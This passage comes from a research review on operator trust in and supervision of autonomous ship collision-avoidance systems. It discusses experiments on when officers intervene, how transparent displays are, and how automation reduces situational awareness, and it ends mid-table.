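The network's results look more precise than they are. During the avoiding action, it estimates a 33% chance of low trust when the ship turns left with standard timing, and a 28% chance of high trust when it turns right with the same timing. Only 26 officers saw each of these runs, so one officer's answer can change a percentage by almost four points. The officers' preference for the right turn is still credible, but the evidence for it is the direct comparison of their ratings, not the network's percentages.

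Song and colleagues also varied the network's probabilities by 30% and found that the ship's perceived competence had the most influence on high final trust. But they had linked competence directly to final trust in the network, and their measure of competence includes how far officers could count on the ship and how much faith they had in it. That makes it close to a second measure of trust, so it was almost certain to matter. The influence of each stage on the next is also partly a result of the decision to connect the stages in a chain.

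### Reproducing a pattern and predicting a new one

*Model evaluation in human factors and ergonomics (HFE) sciences* (Poornikoo and Øvergård, 2023) proposes criteria for judging models and applies them to models of trust in automation. It compares whether the models explain why trust changes, whether they can be tested, whether evidence supports them and how well they predict. Poornikoo and Øvergård found that conceptual models, which set out causes without calculating anything, help to identify what affects trust but are hard to turn into measurements. They found that computational models are easier to test and predict better, but cover only some of the causes and explain less.

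Lee and See's account of trust includes workload, self-confidence and lack of time. The illustration with 20 encounters leaves all of these out, which is why it can produce a figure such as 47.3. Poornikoo and colleagues used feedback loops to try to keep more of the causes, but tested only part of the resulting model on people. Song's network is easy to inspect, but it cannot represent a fault. The researchers left out the ship's performance because it hardly varied in their experiment.

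A model can easily meet one of these criteria if its developers already know the pattern it should produce. Poornikoo and colleagues report that their simulated trust behaves consistently with earlier observations of people. This is a useful check for mistakes, but models with quite different rules can produce the same agreement. In the illustration, the versions with and without the cut-off at 50 produce the same numbers when the fault comes late, so an experiment with only late faults could not distinguish them, however many people took part.

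Fitting a model to data is a stronger test, though how much stronger depends on the data. *A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation* used an experiment in which 33 people supervised a swarm of robots both to calibrate its model and to evaluate it. Matching people whose answers helped set a model's constants is weaker evidence than correctly predicting a new person's trust. What Song and colleagues call "predictive reasoning" is weaker still, because they used the network to predict trust after each manoeuvre but did not compare the predictions with ratings from officers outside the original 26.

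The best argument for these models is that they can suggest which experiments to run. Poornikoo's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Perspective on Human-Automation Interaction (HAI)* (2024), which builds on the criteria, recommends simulation for interactions that would be too dangerous, costly or impractical to study in real operations. For example, it would be too dangerous to make a cargo ship fail in traffic to study how its operator reacts. Simulation is convenient in such cases, but its results may still be wrong.

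A useful next experiment would randomly assign participants to experience the same fault in either their third encounter or their eighteenth. Kraus et al. (2019) did part of this with automated cars in *The more you know*. They measured trust repeatedly during a simulated drive in which only one group experienced a malfunction. A second experiment also varied transparency, meaning how much the system showed of its workings. The ship experiment would also vary when the fault occurs and let participants take control. If the feedback loop in the illustration is right, many people in the early group will start steering by hand and their trust will stay low. If it is wrong, they will leave the system in control and their trust will recover. The researchers would therefore have to record interventions as well as trust ratings.

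## Whether supervisors intervene when they should

An experiment in a Norwegian ship simulator recorded when supervisors took control and compared their choices with experts' judgments of when they should have. *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) first reported this experiment. Two of the three researchers published a fuller analysis in 2024. It almost certainly covers the same sessions, because the number of navigators, the number of scenarios and the ferry traffic all match.

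### Eight encounters in Storfjorden

Seven navigators supervised an 80-metre container ship in Storfjorden, a fjord in north-western Norway that coastal ferries cross every half hour. The researchers built eight scenarios from records of 1,010 real ferry crossings. They picked difficult crossings, and in several the real ships had departed from the COLREGs.

The researchers told participants that they were in a remote operation centre, in charge of eight ships. They knew the ships' positions but could not follow their situations in detail. When a ship met difficult traffic, the system raised a red flag and the participant went to the ship's bridge, a full-mission simulator. An electronic chart there showed the ship's original route and, as a dotted red line, the manoeuvre the system would begin one to two minutes after the alert. In that time participants could check the radar, the chart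 and the view outside, and then either leave the system in control or steer the ship themselves. Sometimes the system's plan was to hold course and speed because the other ships had to give way.

The alert indicated only that the traffic was difficult, not whether the plan was good, so participants had to spot a bad plan unaided, as they would in a takeover.

An experienced navigator, not an AI, had drawn every manoeuvre in advance, and the autopilot followed the line. The participants did not know this. In four of the eight scenarios, the navigator deliberately drew a poor manoeuvre. Three experts independently assessed whether each scenario called for an intervention, and the method drops any scenario on which they disagree.

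The participants were near the start of their careers. The 2024 analysis calls them second-year deck officers, while Madsen and colleagues describe them as final-year deck officer students with at least two years at sea.

### Sensitivity and specificity

The researchers scored each run in one of the four ways that signal detection theory allows: a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection. An intervention that came too late counted as a miss. From these counts they calculated two rates:

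Sensitivity = hits ÷ all runs that needed an intervention

Specificity = correct rejections ÷ all runs that needed none

Sensitivity is how often supervisors step in when they should, and specificity is how often they hold back when they should. Together they measure calibrated reliance, the behavioural counterpart of calibrated trust. Neither is enough alone, because an officer who always takes control has perfect sensitivity and one who never does has perfect specificity. Accuracy is the share of all runs that supervisors judge correctly.

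Across the 56 runs, there happened to be as many hits as correct rejections, and as many misses as false alarms, so sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were all equal. These matching counts also mean that 28 runs needed an intervention (hits plus misses) and 28 did not (correct rejections plus false alarms), which is consistent with four of the eight manoeuvres being poor.

### The officer who nearly always intervened and the one who rarely did

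Officers behaved very differently in the same eight scenarios. Officer 1 intervened in seven of them and officer 4 in only two.

| Supervisor | Interventions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | 7 of 8 | 100% | 25% | 63% |
| Officer 4 | 2 of 8 | 25% or 50% | 75% or 100% | 50% to 75% |
| Someone who always intervenes | 8 of 8 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Someone who never intervenes | 0 of 8 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

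Officer 1 caught all four bad plans but also overrode three of the four good ones. Officer 4 intervened only twice and therefore missed at least two bad plans. At least one of those interventions was justified, because it came in scenario 8, where every officer correctly intervened. Officer 7 had the highest accuracy of the group and did well both at catching bad plans and at leaving good ones alone.

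These results also set an upper limit on the group's overall accuracy. Five officers intervened needlessly in scenario 5, and officer 1 did so in at least two other scenarios, so there were at least seven false alarms. There were as many misses as false alarms, so the group made at least 14 mistakes in 56 runs. Its accuracy was therefore at most 75%, compared with an average of 50% for tossing a coin.

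Needless interventions may reflect impatience rather than distrust. The researchers suggest something like distrust in officer 1 and overtrust in officer 4, but several people who intervened needlessly said in interviews that they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as soon as possible. Many interventions came early, the fastest after 15 seconds, and two participants complained in Madsen and colleagues' questionnaire that the system should have started its manoeuvre sooner. If an officer liked the plan but was tired of waiting for it, the intervention would count as a false alarm here. Under the COLREGs, the give-way ship must act early, so this impatience is good seamanship, and a button that started the proposed manoeuvre at once might have prevented some of the "errors". The control log alone isn't enough to distinguish these officers from those who thought the plan was wrong.

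### Five needless interventions in scenario 5

In scenario 5 the system's plan was sound, but five of the seven officers overrode it. One of the other vessels, a ferry, gave way to a larger cruise ship even though the ferry was the stand-on vessel.

*Safe and efficient maneuvering of a Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship* (2022) notes that mariners sometimes depart from the steering rules to make their own operations more efficient, or out of courtesy to a ship that is harder to manoeuvre. An officer who applied the rules strictly in scenario 5 would have predicted the wrong movement for the ferry, and perhaps judged the system's plan against a traffic situation that never developed. This would be a level 3 failure of situational awareness, even though the officer had perceived every ship correctly.

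Two of the five officers then steered into a close-quarters situation, in which the ships came uncomfortably near each other. Interviews afterwards showed that neither officer had noticed, and both thought their actions and awareness had been adequate. This illustrates the weakness of self-rated awareness described earlier, and shows that taking control is not always the cautious choice.

The 2024 analysis suggests that sensitivity is probably the more important rate, since a missed failure could lead to an accident. This is reasonable in general but less clearly true of these eight scenarios. According to Madsen and colleagues, none of the poor manoeuvres would have caused a collision, although better ones existed (the later analysis calls some of the proposals dangerous). An officer who missed a bad plan may therefore have had an inefficient or uncomfortable passage, while two officers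 who rejected a good plan created a hazard. How readily supervisors should intervene depends on how bad the system's mistakes are and how well the supervisors steer after a minute or two on the bridge.

### Whether complexity was the problem

The researchers conclude that officers supervised well in simple traffic and less well in complex traffic, and their explanation is plausible. If one ship approaches from starboard and the dotted line turns to starboard, an officer can infer that the system has detected the ship, has judged that its own ship must give way, and is turning for that reason. When several ships are nearby, there can be more than one possible reason for the same line.

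In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard. The system's suggested route passed behind the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second, but to participants it seemed to turn to port and pass ahead of both. The manoeuvre was poor anyway, so participants who rejected it because of this misreading would have scored a hit for the wrong reason. Five of the seven participants told Madsen and colleagues that the system's suggestions were much harder to understand when it had to take more than one ship into account.

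The scores are weaker evidence for the conclusion, because they could reflect how readily officers intervene rather than how difficult the scenarios were. All seven officers were right in scenario 8, which needed an intervention, and only two were right in scenario 5, which didn't. Seven intervened in the first and five in the second, so they acted in much the same way in both. An officer inclined to take control whenever the traffic looks awkward would be right in scenario 8 and wrong in scenario 5 without having understood either. The researchers observe that officers tended to intervene when the system's decision was hard to explain. To separate difficulty from this inclination, an experiment would need pairs of scenarios with the same traffic, where the system's plan is good in one and bad in the other.

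### Feeling that one understands the system

After the eight scenarios, participants marked on a line how easily they had understood the way the system arrived at its suggestions. Madsen and colleagues converted the marks into percentages, which ranged from 21% to 78% and averaged 59%. The 2024 analysis found no clear evidence that participants who felt they understood the system were more accurate, or that those who felt they didn't were quicker to take over.

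This result would be important if true, because supervisors who can't tell whether they understand a system also can't tell when to ask for help. But a study of seven people can hardly establish it. With a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have missed even a fairly strong link between understanding and accuracy. Each person also gave one rating for all eight scenarios, which doesn't separate the plans they understood from those they didn't.

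The trust ratings also have no common scale with the system's performance. On average, participants rated the system's trustworthiness at 58% and its accuracy at 60%, and they were less comfortable with relying on it for critical decisions (44%). The plan was good in 50% of scenarios, but the closeness of that figure to the 60% doesn't show that their trust was about right. It is more telling that two of the seven participants recalled no misleading suggestions, although half of the manoeuvres they had seen were poor by design.

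### How much seven officers can show

In scenario 5, two of the seven officers (29%) decided correctly, but seven other officers of the same kind might easily produce a different result. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 8% to 64% by Wilson's method, which is standard, and 4% to 71% by a more conservative method. The true rate could therefore be so low that almost every officer would override the good plan, or high enough that most would leave it alone. The experiment shows that needless intervention can happen in a scenario like this, but not whether it is typical.

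Treating all 56 runs as independent trials would overstate the precision of the pooled result. Officer 1 was inclined to take over and officer 4 wasn't, so knowing what either did in seven scenarios helps predict the eighth. If the group got 75% of the runs right, the most it can have achieved, the same method would give an interval of 62% to 84% on the assumption of independence.

A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. With eight runs per person and an invented correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.4, so the 56 runs carry about as much information as 23 independent ones. The interval widens to between 55% and 88%, with a lower end not far above the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

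Even this correction is incomplete because results also cluster by scenario. Only four scenarios had a bad plan, all in one stretch of one fjord. Testing a hundred more officers would give a precise estimate of how people handle those four plans, but would show very little about how they would handle a fifth.

The researchers acknowledge that both numbers are small and encourage further work. They also published the scenario descriptions and the experts' assessments, which should make the experiment easier to repeat. Their own group extended the experiment rather than repeating it. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) tested displays that explain the manoeuvre. Small samples remain common in this field. For example, *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) gathered opinions on such explanations from four mariners.

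### When bad plans are rare

Half the runs in Storfjorden needed an intervention. No company would put such a system to sea, and the proportion greatly affects how to interpret an intervention.

Suppose supervisors override 75% of bad plans (sensitivity) and accept 75% of good ones (specificity). If half the plans are bad, as in the experiment, then in 1,000 situations supervisors would override 375 bad plans and 125 good ones. Of these 500 interventions, 75% would be justified.

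Suppose that only one encounter in 1,000 needs an intervention and that supervisors behave as before. Per 1,000 encounters, they would catch 75% of the bad plans, an average of 0.75, and override 25% of the 999 good ones, or about 250. About 0.3% of their interventions (0.75 ÷ 250.5) would be justified, so more than 300 would be needless for each one that was needed.

| Encounters that need an intervention | Justified interventions per 1,000 encounters | Needless interventions per 1,000 encounters | Share justified |
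|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 375 | 125 | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 75 | 225 | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.5 | 247.5 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.75 | 249.75 | 0.3% |

Supervisors are equally skilled in every row, but as the system improves, a supervisor who overrules it is more likely to be wrong. Even at 99% specificity, 93% of interventions in the last row would be needless. For half of those interventions to be justified, supervisors would have to override a good plan no more than about three times in 4,000 encounters. A study with eight scenarios per person can't measure a rate that low, and regulators would have to decide how many trials an approval needs.

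The 0.3% figure is not a forecast. The 75% is itself a ceiling, and it comes from encounters that the researchers chose because they were hard. An officer watching a ship make an ordinary turn to starboard in an empty fjord would surely take over less than a quarter of the time. The alert would also filter out most easy encounters. If it sounded in 50 of every 1,000 encounters, and those 50 always included the bad one, supervisors would make about 13 interventions, 6% of them justified. That is 20 times the 0.3% figure but still far below the experiment's 75%.

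Supervisors would probably behave differently too. When every second plan is bad, they have good reason to be suspicious of the next one. After several hundred good plans in a row, the same people might override far fewer good plans and also miss more of the bad ones, so neither rate from Storfjorden would necessarily hold.

### What the test gains over trust ratings

Unlike Song's participants, the Storfjorden officers could act, and the quality of the plans varied, so the researchers could identify both unnecessary and missed interventions. The ship followed the same planned line until someone took over, so every officer faced the same situation when deciding whether to intervene. That makes the method well suited to comparing two displays, even if its absolute scores mean little outside the simulator.

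In the study, however, the alert always worked, so participants never had to notice trouble by themselves. In interviews they all thought such a system would be helpful, and one valued it because it "gives you an indication of the danger", even when its solution was not the best. An operator ashore who receives no alert, or a late one, loses this help. Crewed ships have the same difficulty. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* notes that junior officers may call the master too late for the master to take decisive action.

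The one-to-two-minute warning was a compromise. An earlier alert would give the officer more time to look around, but its prediction would be less certain, leading to more false or missed alarms. Participants also arrived fresh on the bridge, whereas *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024) had participants watch passively for 5 or 30 minutes before they had to intervene.

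The officers were used to simulators but had never worked with this system. Over eight runs they had little chance to learn what it did badly, and they had no feedback from months of service. Experience could improve their judgement if the system's mistakes follow a pattern that people can learn, but it could also make them complacent. These data don't show which is more likely.

The participants also faced no penalty for intervening. According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, the contract for Norway's Lavik–Oppedal ferry route requires a log of every manual override, and the operator may face penalties of up to NOK 240 million if it misses its automation targets. Aalberg, whose survey of bridge officers was described earlier, expects crews to act when danger is obvious but warns that such penalties may make them slower to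 take control when they are unsure. That hesitation would reduce false alarms and increase misses. Sensitivity and specificity measured in a simulator therefore depend on the simulator's incentives, and a company could change both by changing the incentives, even with the same officers and software.

Finally, the scores depend on the experts being right. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, point out that COLREGs terms such as "ample time" and "good seamanship" are hard to turn into a pass-or-fail test, so a human tester usually makes the final judgement. *Towards Automated Performance Assessment for Maritime Navigation* notes that experts' judgements are not perfectly reliable when they grade trainees in simulators.

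Requiring three experts to agree reduces this risk but also changes what the experiment tests, because it excludes encounters that divide experienced navigators. Those are the encounters in which a supervisor most needs good judgement. The experts can also replay a scenario before they decide, and one who has seen the ferry give way to the cruise ship knows that the system's plan will work. The officers in scenario 5 had at most two minutes and could not see the ending, so some of their five "needless" interventions may have been reasonable given what they knew. Researchers could check this by having a second panel of experts judge the same scenarios live, under the same time limit, and scoring them as they scored the officers.

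## Showing operators the system's reasoning

The officers in Storfjorden could see the system's planned course, shown as a dotted red line, but not the reasons for it. Madsen and colleagues called this "minimal explainability", and most of the officers found the line hard to interpret once several ships were nearby. One remedy is transparency, which means showing the operator what the system has detected, how it reasons and what it plans to do. Experiments suggest that this helps people understand the system, but there is much less evidence that it helps them notice when the system is wrong.

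### Layers of information for one crossing

A display can present this information in layers. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) presents three versions of a radar screen for a head-on encounter, drawn as groundwork for an experiment. The simplest shows the system's decision, with the planned track for the next 18 minutes, the letters "GW" for give way, and a note that a 12-degree turn to starboard is about to begin.

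The second version adds the analysis behind the decision. It shows the ship on a collision course in red and another ship relevant to the manoeuvre in orange, labels the type of encounter, and marks where the autonomous ship has room to turn. The third adds the system's inputs, with a green circle around every target it has detected and a table showing the state of its sensors.

The system works in the opposite order, detecting ships first and planning last. Van de Merwe and colleagues reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and then how it reached its answer.

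Later researchers have added the manoeuvres that the system rejected. The table applies all four layers to the crossing described at the start, with a fishing boat behind the westbound ship.

| Layer | What the operator sees | Awareness it should help | A mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects detected | Markers on the westbound ship and the fishing boat | Level 1 | The fishing boat has a radar echo but no marker |
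| Risk assessed | The westbound ship in red, with a label showing that the autonomous ship must give way | Level 2 | The label shows the autonomous ship as the stand-on vessel |
| Manoeuvre planned | A track that turns to starboard and passes behind the westbound ship | Level 3 | The track runs too close to the fishing boat |
| Alternatives rejected | A turn to port, with the reason for rejecting it | Levels 2 and 3 | The reason depends on a wrong prediction of the other ship's course |

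If the operator sees only the planned track, a straight line is ambiguous. The system may have found no risk, concluded that the other ship must give way, or failed to detect that ship. The display's other layers can show which of these happened. But the operator will notice that a marker is missing only if they have found the ship independently, on the radar or through a camera.

Van de Merwe and colleagues expected that showing every layer all the time would overload the operator, so experiments are needed to determine how much to show.

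### Thirty-four navigators and four levels of transparency

In the experiment that followed, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret what a collision-avoidance system was showing them. The experiment used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

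Navigators' situational awareness improved as transparency increased, and their mental workload did not rise. Complex traffic lowered their awareness, increased their workload and slowed them down at every level of transparency except level 2 (here, understanding the system's reasoning), which cancelled out the effect of complexity. This is encouraging because the Storfjorden officers had difficulties in crowded traffic.

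However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful where time is short. In the example crossing, an operator who starts reading 20 minutes before a collision has plenty of time for some delay, but an officer called to the bridge a minute before the manoeuvre may not.

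The gain in awareness may arise partly because the display shows navigators the answers to the questions they are asked. If the display colours one ship red because the system rates it the greatest risk, a navigator asked which ship the system rates riskiest can read the answer off the screen. The gain is useful because a supervisor needs to know the system's assessment, but a navigator can read a mistaken assessment as accurately as a correct one.

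The traffic may also have been easier than it sounds. Van de Merwe and colleagues prepared 70 situations for the experiment with the help of working navigators. In the complex ones, obstacles such as a buoy prevented the autonomous ship from making certain manoeuvres. The ship was never on a collision course with more than one vessel, and none of the situations included bad weather or technical failures. In Storfjorden, by contrast, a ferry broke the rules and half of the system's plans were poor.

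The experiment in van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, supports the claim that navigators understand a system better when they can see its reasoning. The thesis also presents transparency as an important prerequisite for safe supervision. This broader claim is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because navigators had to interpret the system and did not have to decide whether to overrule it.

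### A preference for seeing the future

Madsen and colleagues, including van de Merwe, extended the idea in 2025. They designed layers that used labels, diagrams and simulations, and tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators, using SAGAT to measure situational awareness.

Participants preferred the layers that improved their foresight (level 3 awareness). This makes sense because an officer can find other ships on the radar but cannot know what the system will do without the layers. The layers did not improve all three levels of awareness equally, so better foresight does not guarantee a better grasp of the current situation.

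Preferring displays that predict vessel movements also carries some risk, because officers may rely on the display's prediction instead of making their own. In the Storfjorden scenario where the ferry gave way to a cruise ship, a simulation that assumed every vessel would follow the COLREGs would have shown the ferry in the wrong place, and an officer who relied on it could have become more confident without being better informed.

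Madsen and colleagues also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. This resembles one Antwerp respondent's fear that officers would stop thinking for themselves, but the tendency is hard to interpret without knowing how good the plans were. A supervisor should leave a sound plan alone, so passivity is a problem only if officers are equally passive when the plan is poor.

### A confidence figure that made no difference

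A system can display its confidence level instead of explaining its reasoning. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) tested this in a simple ship task and found no benefit. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), by the same researchers, reports the same experiment in more detail with new analyses, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Fifty-six psychology undergraduates took part online. In each of 40 short trials, they decided how to steer past one other ship, and a decision aid recommended turning left, turning right or not turning. Half of the students also saw the aid's confidence in its recommendation.

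| | With confidence figure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the aid when its recommended turn was correct | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Followed the aid when its recommended turn was wrong | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| Average trust, out of 10 | 7.2 | 8.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In the second row, which matters most for safety, the group with more information did slightly worse. But the evidence that the figure made no difference when the advice was wrong is weak. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the data were only about twice as likely if the figure had no effect as if it had one.

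The confidence figure also gave the students little to act on, as a comparison with the aid's real accuracy shows.

| Difficulty | Trials with a recommended turn | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% |
| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | 73% |
| Difficult | 12 | 65–69% | 59% |

The aid's accuracy varied by 41 percentage points, but the confidence figure varied by at most 15. The figure was too low when the aid was always right and too high when the aid was often wrong. Even the lowest figure was well above 50%, so a student who believed it and was unsure what to do had good reason to follow the advice every time. A figure that fell to 20% when the aid was probably wrong might have had a very different effect.

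The students followed the aid less on difficult trials, whether or not they saw the figure. Pharmer and colleagues think the students learned from feedback that the aid made more mistakes on these trials. If so, they already knew most of what the figure showed.

In the trials with wrong advice, students who followed it passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels on the screen, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. The aid's advice counted as wrong if another turn scored better on a combination of distance, efficiency and the COLREGs, so "wrong" did not necessarily mean dangerous. If these distances are right, the students were safer following the wrong advice than rejecting it, and the experiment is a poor test of whether a confidence figure protects people from dangerous recommendations.

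Pharmer and colleagues are more positive about explaining the aid before the task. In another experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took the COLREGs into account. When it correctly recommended turning left, against the usual rule, they followed it 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study without this explanation. But the 2025 paper elsewhere gives the earlier figure as 63%, in which case there was no improvement. The researchers had also changed the aid so that it did take the rules into account, so the explanation may not have caused any improvement.

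### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

Evidence from nuclear power is harder to dismiss, because the participants were licensed crews in a realistic, full simulator of a plant. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments. In the first two, the automation worked on individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and protection systems, and transparency improved performance. In the third, the automation took over whole procedures, and the benefit disappeared.

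According to the review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), the displays in the first two experiments showed what the automation was doing, partly by marking its activity next to the component concerned. Operators found the work less complex, responded faster to disturbances and detected more deviations in the plant. Their awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the system announced what had failed and also why. Operators rated their own awareness, so even that gain may partly reflect confidence.

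In the third experiment, the automation carried out a cold start-up of the plant while operators watched. Two extra displays showed the automation's current step, any alerts, and its past and upcoming actions. The displays did not improve operators' awareness, workload or success in reaching their goals. With them, operators also detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its state less often.

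Supervising an autonomous ship is more like the third experiment than the first two, because the system carries out a whole task and the operator steps in only if necessary. The benefit may have disappeared in that experiment because operators watched the automation's account of its work and monitored the plant itself less closely. An operator at sea might similarly study the system's planned track and look less often at the radar. But the third experiment used different automation and different displays from the other two, so it can't show which change removed the benefit.

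After three experiments of their own, Skraaning and Jamieson turned to other people's research. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviews tests of the most widely used model of transparency, which the US military developed around levels of awareness like Endsley's. The review found the evidence unconvincing. One experiment showed small gains in awareness and another showed none, and designers disagreed about what belonged at each level. "More transparency" can therefore mean different things in different studies, including those on ships.

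None of this justifies hiding what automation does. The same report discusses the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. An automatic flight-control function contributed to both, and its developers had designed it to work unseen in the background.

There is also some evidence that transparency reduces mistakes. The 2022 review of 17 mostly military experiments finds a generally positive trend. In one experiment, people accepted more of an automated agent's good proposals and rejected more of its bad ones as transparency increased. A similar experiment also found more correct decisions. Participants in such tasks often had explicit criteria to check, such as travel time and fuel use, whereas an officer has to judge whether a turn is early enough or a passing distance is safe. Twelve of the 17 experiments also used students or other non-experts.

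### Explaining a manoeuvre by comparing it with another

Telling an officer who would have turned to port why the system chose starboard is more useful than listing everything it considered. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues developed a method they call contrastive explanation for answering such questions.

Their collision-avoidance system considers many possible combinations of course and speed. It gives each one a cost for collision risk, a cost for breaking the COLREGs, a cost for departing from the planned course, and so on, and then chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the method compares it with the original route and with one other manoeuvre, such as the best available turn to port. For each comparison, it picks out a single cost:

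Reason shown = the cost for which (alternative − chosen manoeuvre) is largest

The following numbers are invented, and leave out some of the system's seven costs.

| Cost | Chosen turn to starboard | Original route | Turn to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 30 | 5 |
| Breaking the COLREGs | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Departing from the planned course | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 40 | 22 |

Compared with the original route, the chosen turn improves most on collision risk (30 − 2 = 28), so the display would give the distance at which the ships would pass. Compared with the turn to port, it improves most on compliance with the COLREGs (12 − 0 = 12), so the display would give the rule number. These explanations are brief and accurately reflect the calculation, but they are one-sided because the method only shows a reason in favour of the chosen manoeuvre. In this case, the operator would not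 learn that the turn to port stays slightly closer to the planned course.

A more serious limitation is that the explanation contains only information the system has. If the system has missed the fishing boat, the boat adds nothing to any of the costs. The display will then give a clear reason, consistent with the system's own calculations, for a turn that may lead straight towards the boat. Jose and colleagues could not have observed this problem, because they assumed that the system had perfect information about the positions of all other vessels.

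In a test of the system's explanations, four experienced mariners each watched videos of four encounters and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. They generally found the explanations useful, and particularly liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the information was sufficient for a decision, and their answers suggested it added to their workload. One paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the planned track was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could save time when several ships were involved.

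The mariners accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in one encounter, in which two ships approached head-on. These mariners wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that would break one of the COLREGs. They may have understood the system's reasons and still disagreed, because the system could not talk to other ships. An explanation cannot resolve such a disagreement, though it may reveal it sooner.

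No participants watched the same encounters without explanations, and the researchers did not score decisions as right or wrong. Participants could also pause and rewind the videos. Jose and colleagues call the study exploratory and acknowledge that some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty.

### Understanding the system and catching its mistakes

There is fairly good evidence, mainly from van de Merwe's study of 34 navigators, that transparency improves operators' understanding of the system. It is less certain that transparency improves their understanding of the traffic. Madsen's uneven results suggest that the effect depends on the layer, and the third nuclear experiment suggests that extra displays can draw attention away from the process operators are supposed to watch.

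To catch a mistake, an operator needs both kinds of understanding at once, because they have to notice that the system's picture differs from the real situation. Ratings of an explanation cannot show whether they notice. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* reports that respondents in the Antwerp survey found the assistant's output easy to understand, with an average agreement of only 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5 that it was difficult. But the assistant was always right, so an explanation that was easy to follow never misled them. In Storfjorden, where half of the plans were poor, officers who felt that they understood the system were not clearly better at judging when to intervene.

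A direct test would introduce specific mistakes into the system's assessment of the traffic. In some runs, researchers could remove the fishing boat from the system's list of detected objects while leaving its echo on the radar, then compare how many operators notice the omission with and without the layer of markers. In others, the system could detect every vessel but wrongly identify its own ship as the one that should stand on. The test would also need runs without mistakes, because a display that made operators suspicious of everything would help them find the missing boat too.

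The layer that shows the system's reasons needs this test as much as the markers do. If the system doesn't detect the fishing boat, the operator has a chance to notice that the boat's marker is missing. But a convincing reason for the turn, calculated without the boat, might make the operator less likely to look for it.

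## What navigators miss when automation does more of the work

An operator steering past the westbound ship by hand has to know where both ships are and when to turn, but one who is watching the system steer doesn't need to know this until something goes wrong. She has more time to look for the fishing boat but less reason to. Experiments in Berlin, Newcastle and Gothenburg give some idea of what people in her position lose track of.

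### Freed attention and lost activity

Automation can raise situational awareness by freeing attention. An officer who doesn't have to hold a course or plot positions on a paper chart can spend more time watching the radar and looking outside. Aylward (2022), in *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support*, notes that users of electronic charts believe the charts have reduced their workload, and that such automation can leave officers time for other navigational tasks.

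Automation can also lower awareness, because people keep track of a situation partly by acting on it. To steer towards a waypoint, where the ship changes course, an officer checks the heading, compares it with the chart, sees how the ship responds and thinks ahead to the next turn. Once an autopilot steers, the officer has to make these checks deliberately, and usually nothing happens if one is skipped. Researchers call the resulting loss of awareness the out-of-the-loop problem. It matters most in a takeover, when the operator must work out what is happening before deciding what to do. Remote supervision may make the problem worse.

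Something similar happens to skills over a longer period. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could mostly still scan the instruments and fly by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks: keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising instrument failures.

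Both mechanisms can operate at once. An officer using autopilot might notice more of the scenery but lose track of the next turn, and a single overall awareness score could hide both changes.

### Steering a coaster or watching the autopilot

Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, tested 16 students in Berlin with no nautical training. Each student took a simulated 75-metre coaster along two routes through a Danish fjord. The student steered one route with a joystick, following waypoints on a tablet that served as an electronic chart, and an autopilot steered the other.

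Half the students had a low workload, with occasional beeps that they could ignore or cancel with a button. The other half heard more signals, some of which required them to turn their view or remember a four-digit number for a minute. The researchers used SAGAT, freezing the simulation three times on each route and asking two questions about each level of awareness.

| Level | Questions | Effect of the autopilot | Effect of high workload |
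|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many ships are close by, and of what type? | No significant fall (p = 0.089) | No significant fall (p = 0.249) |
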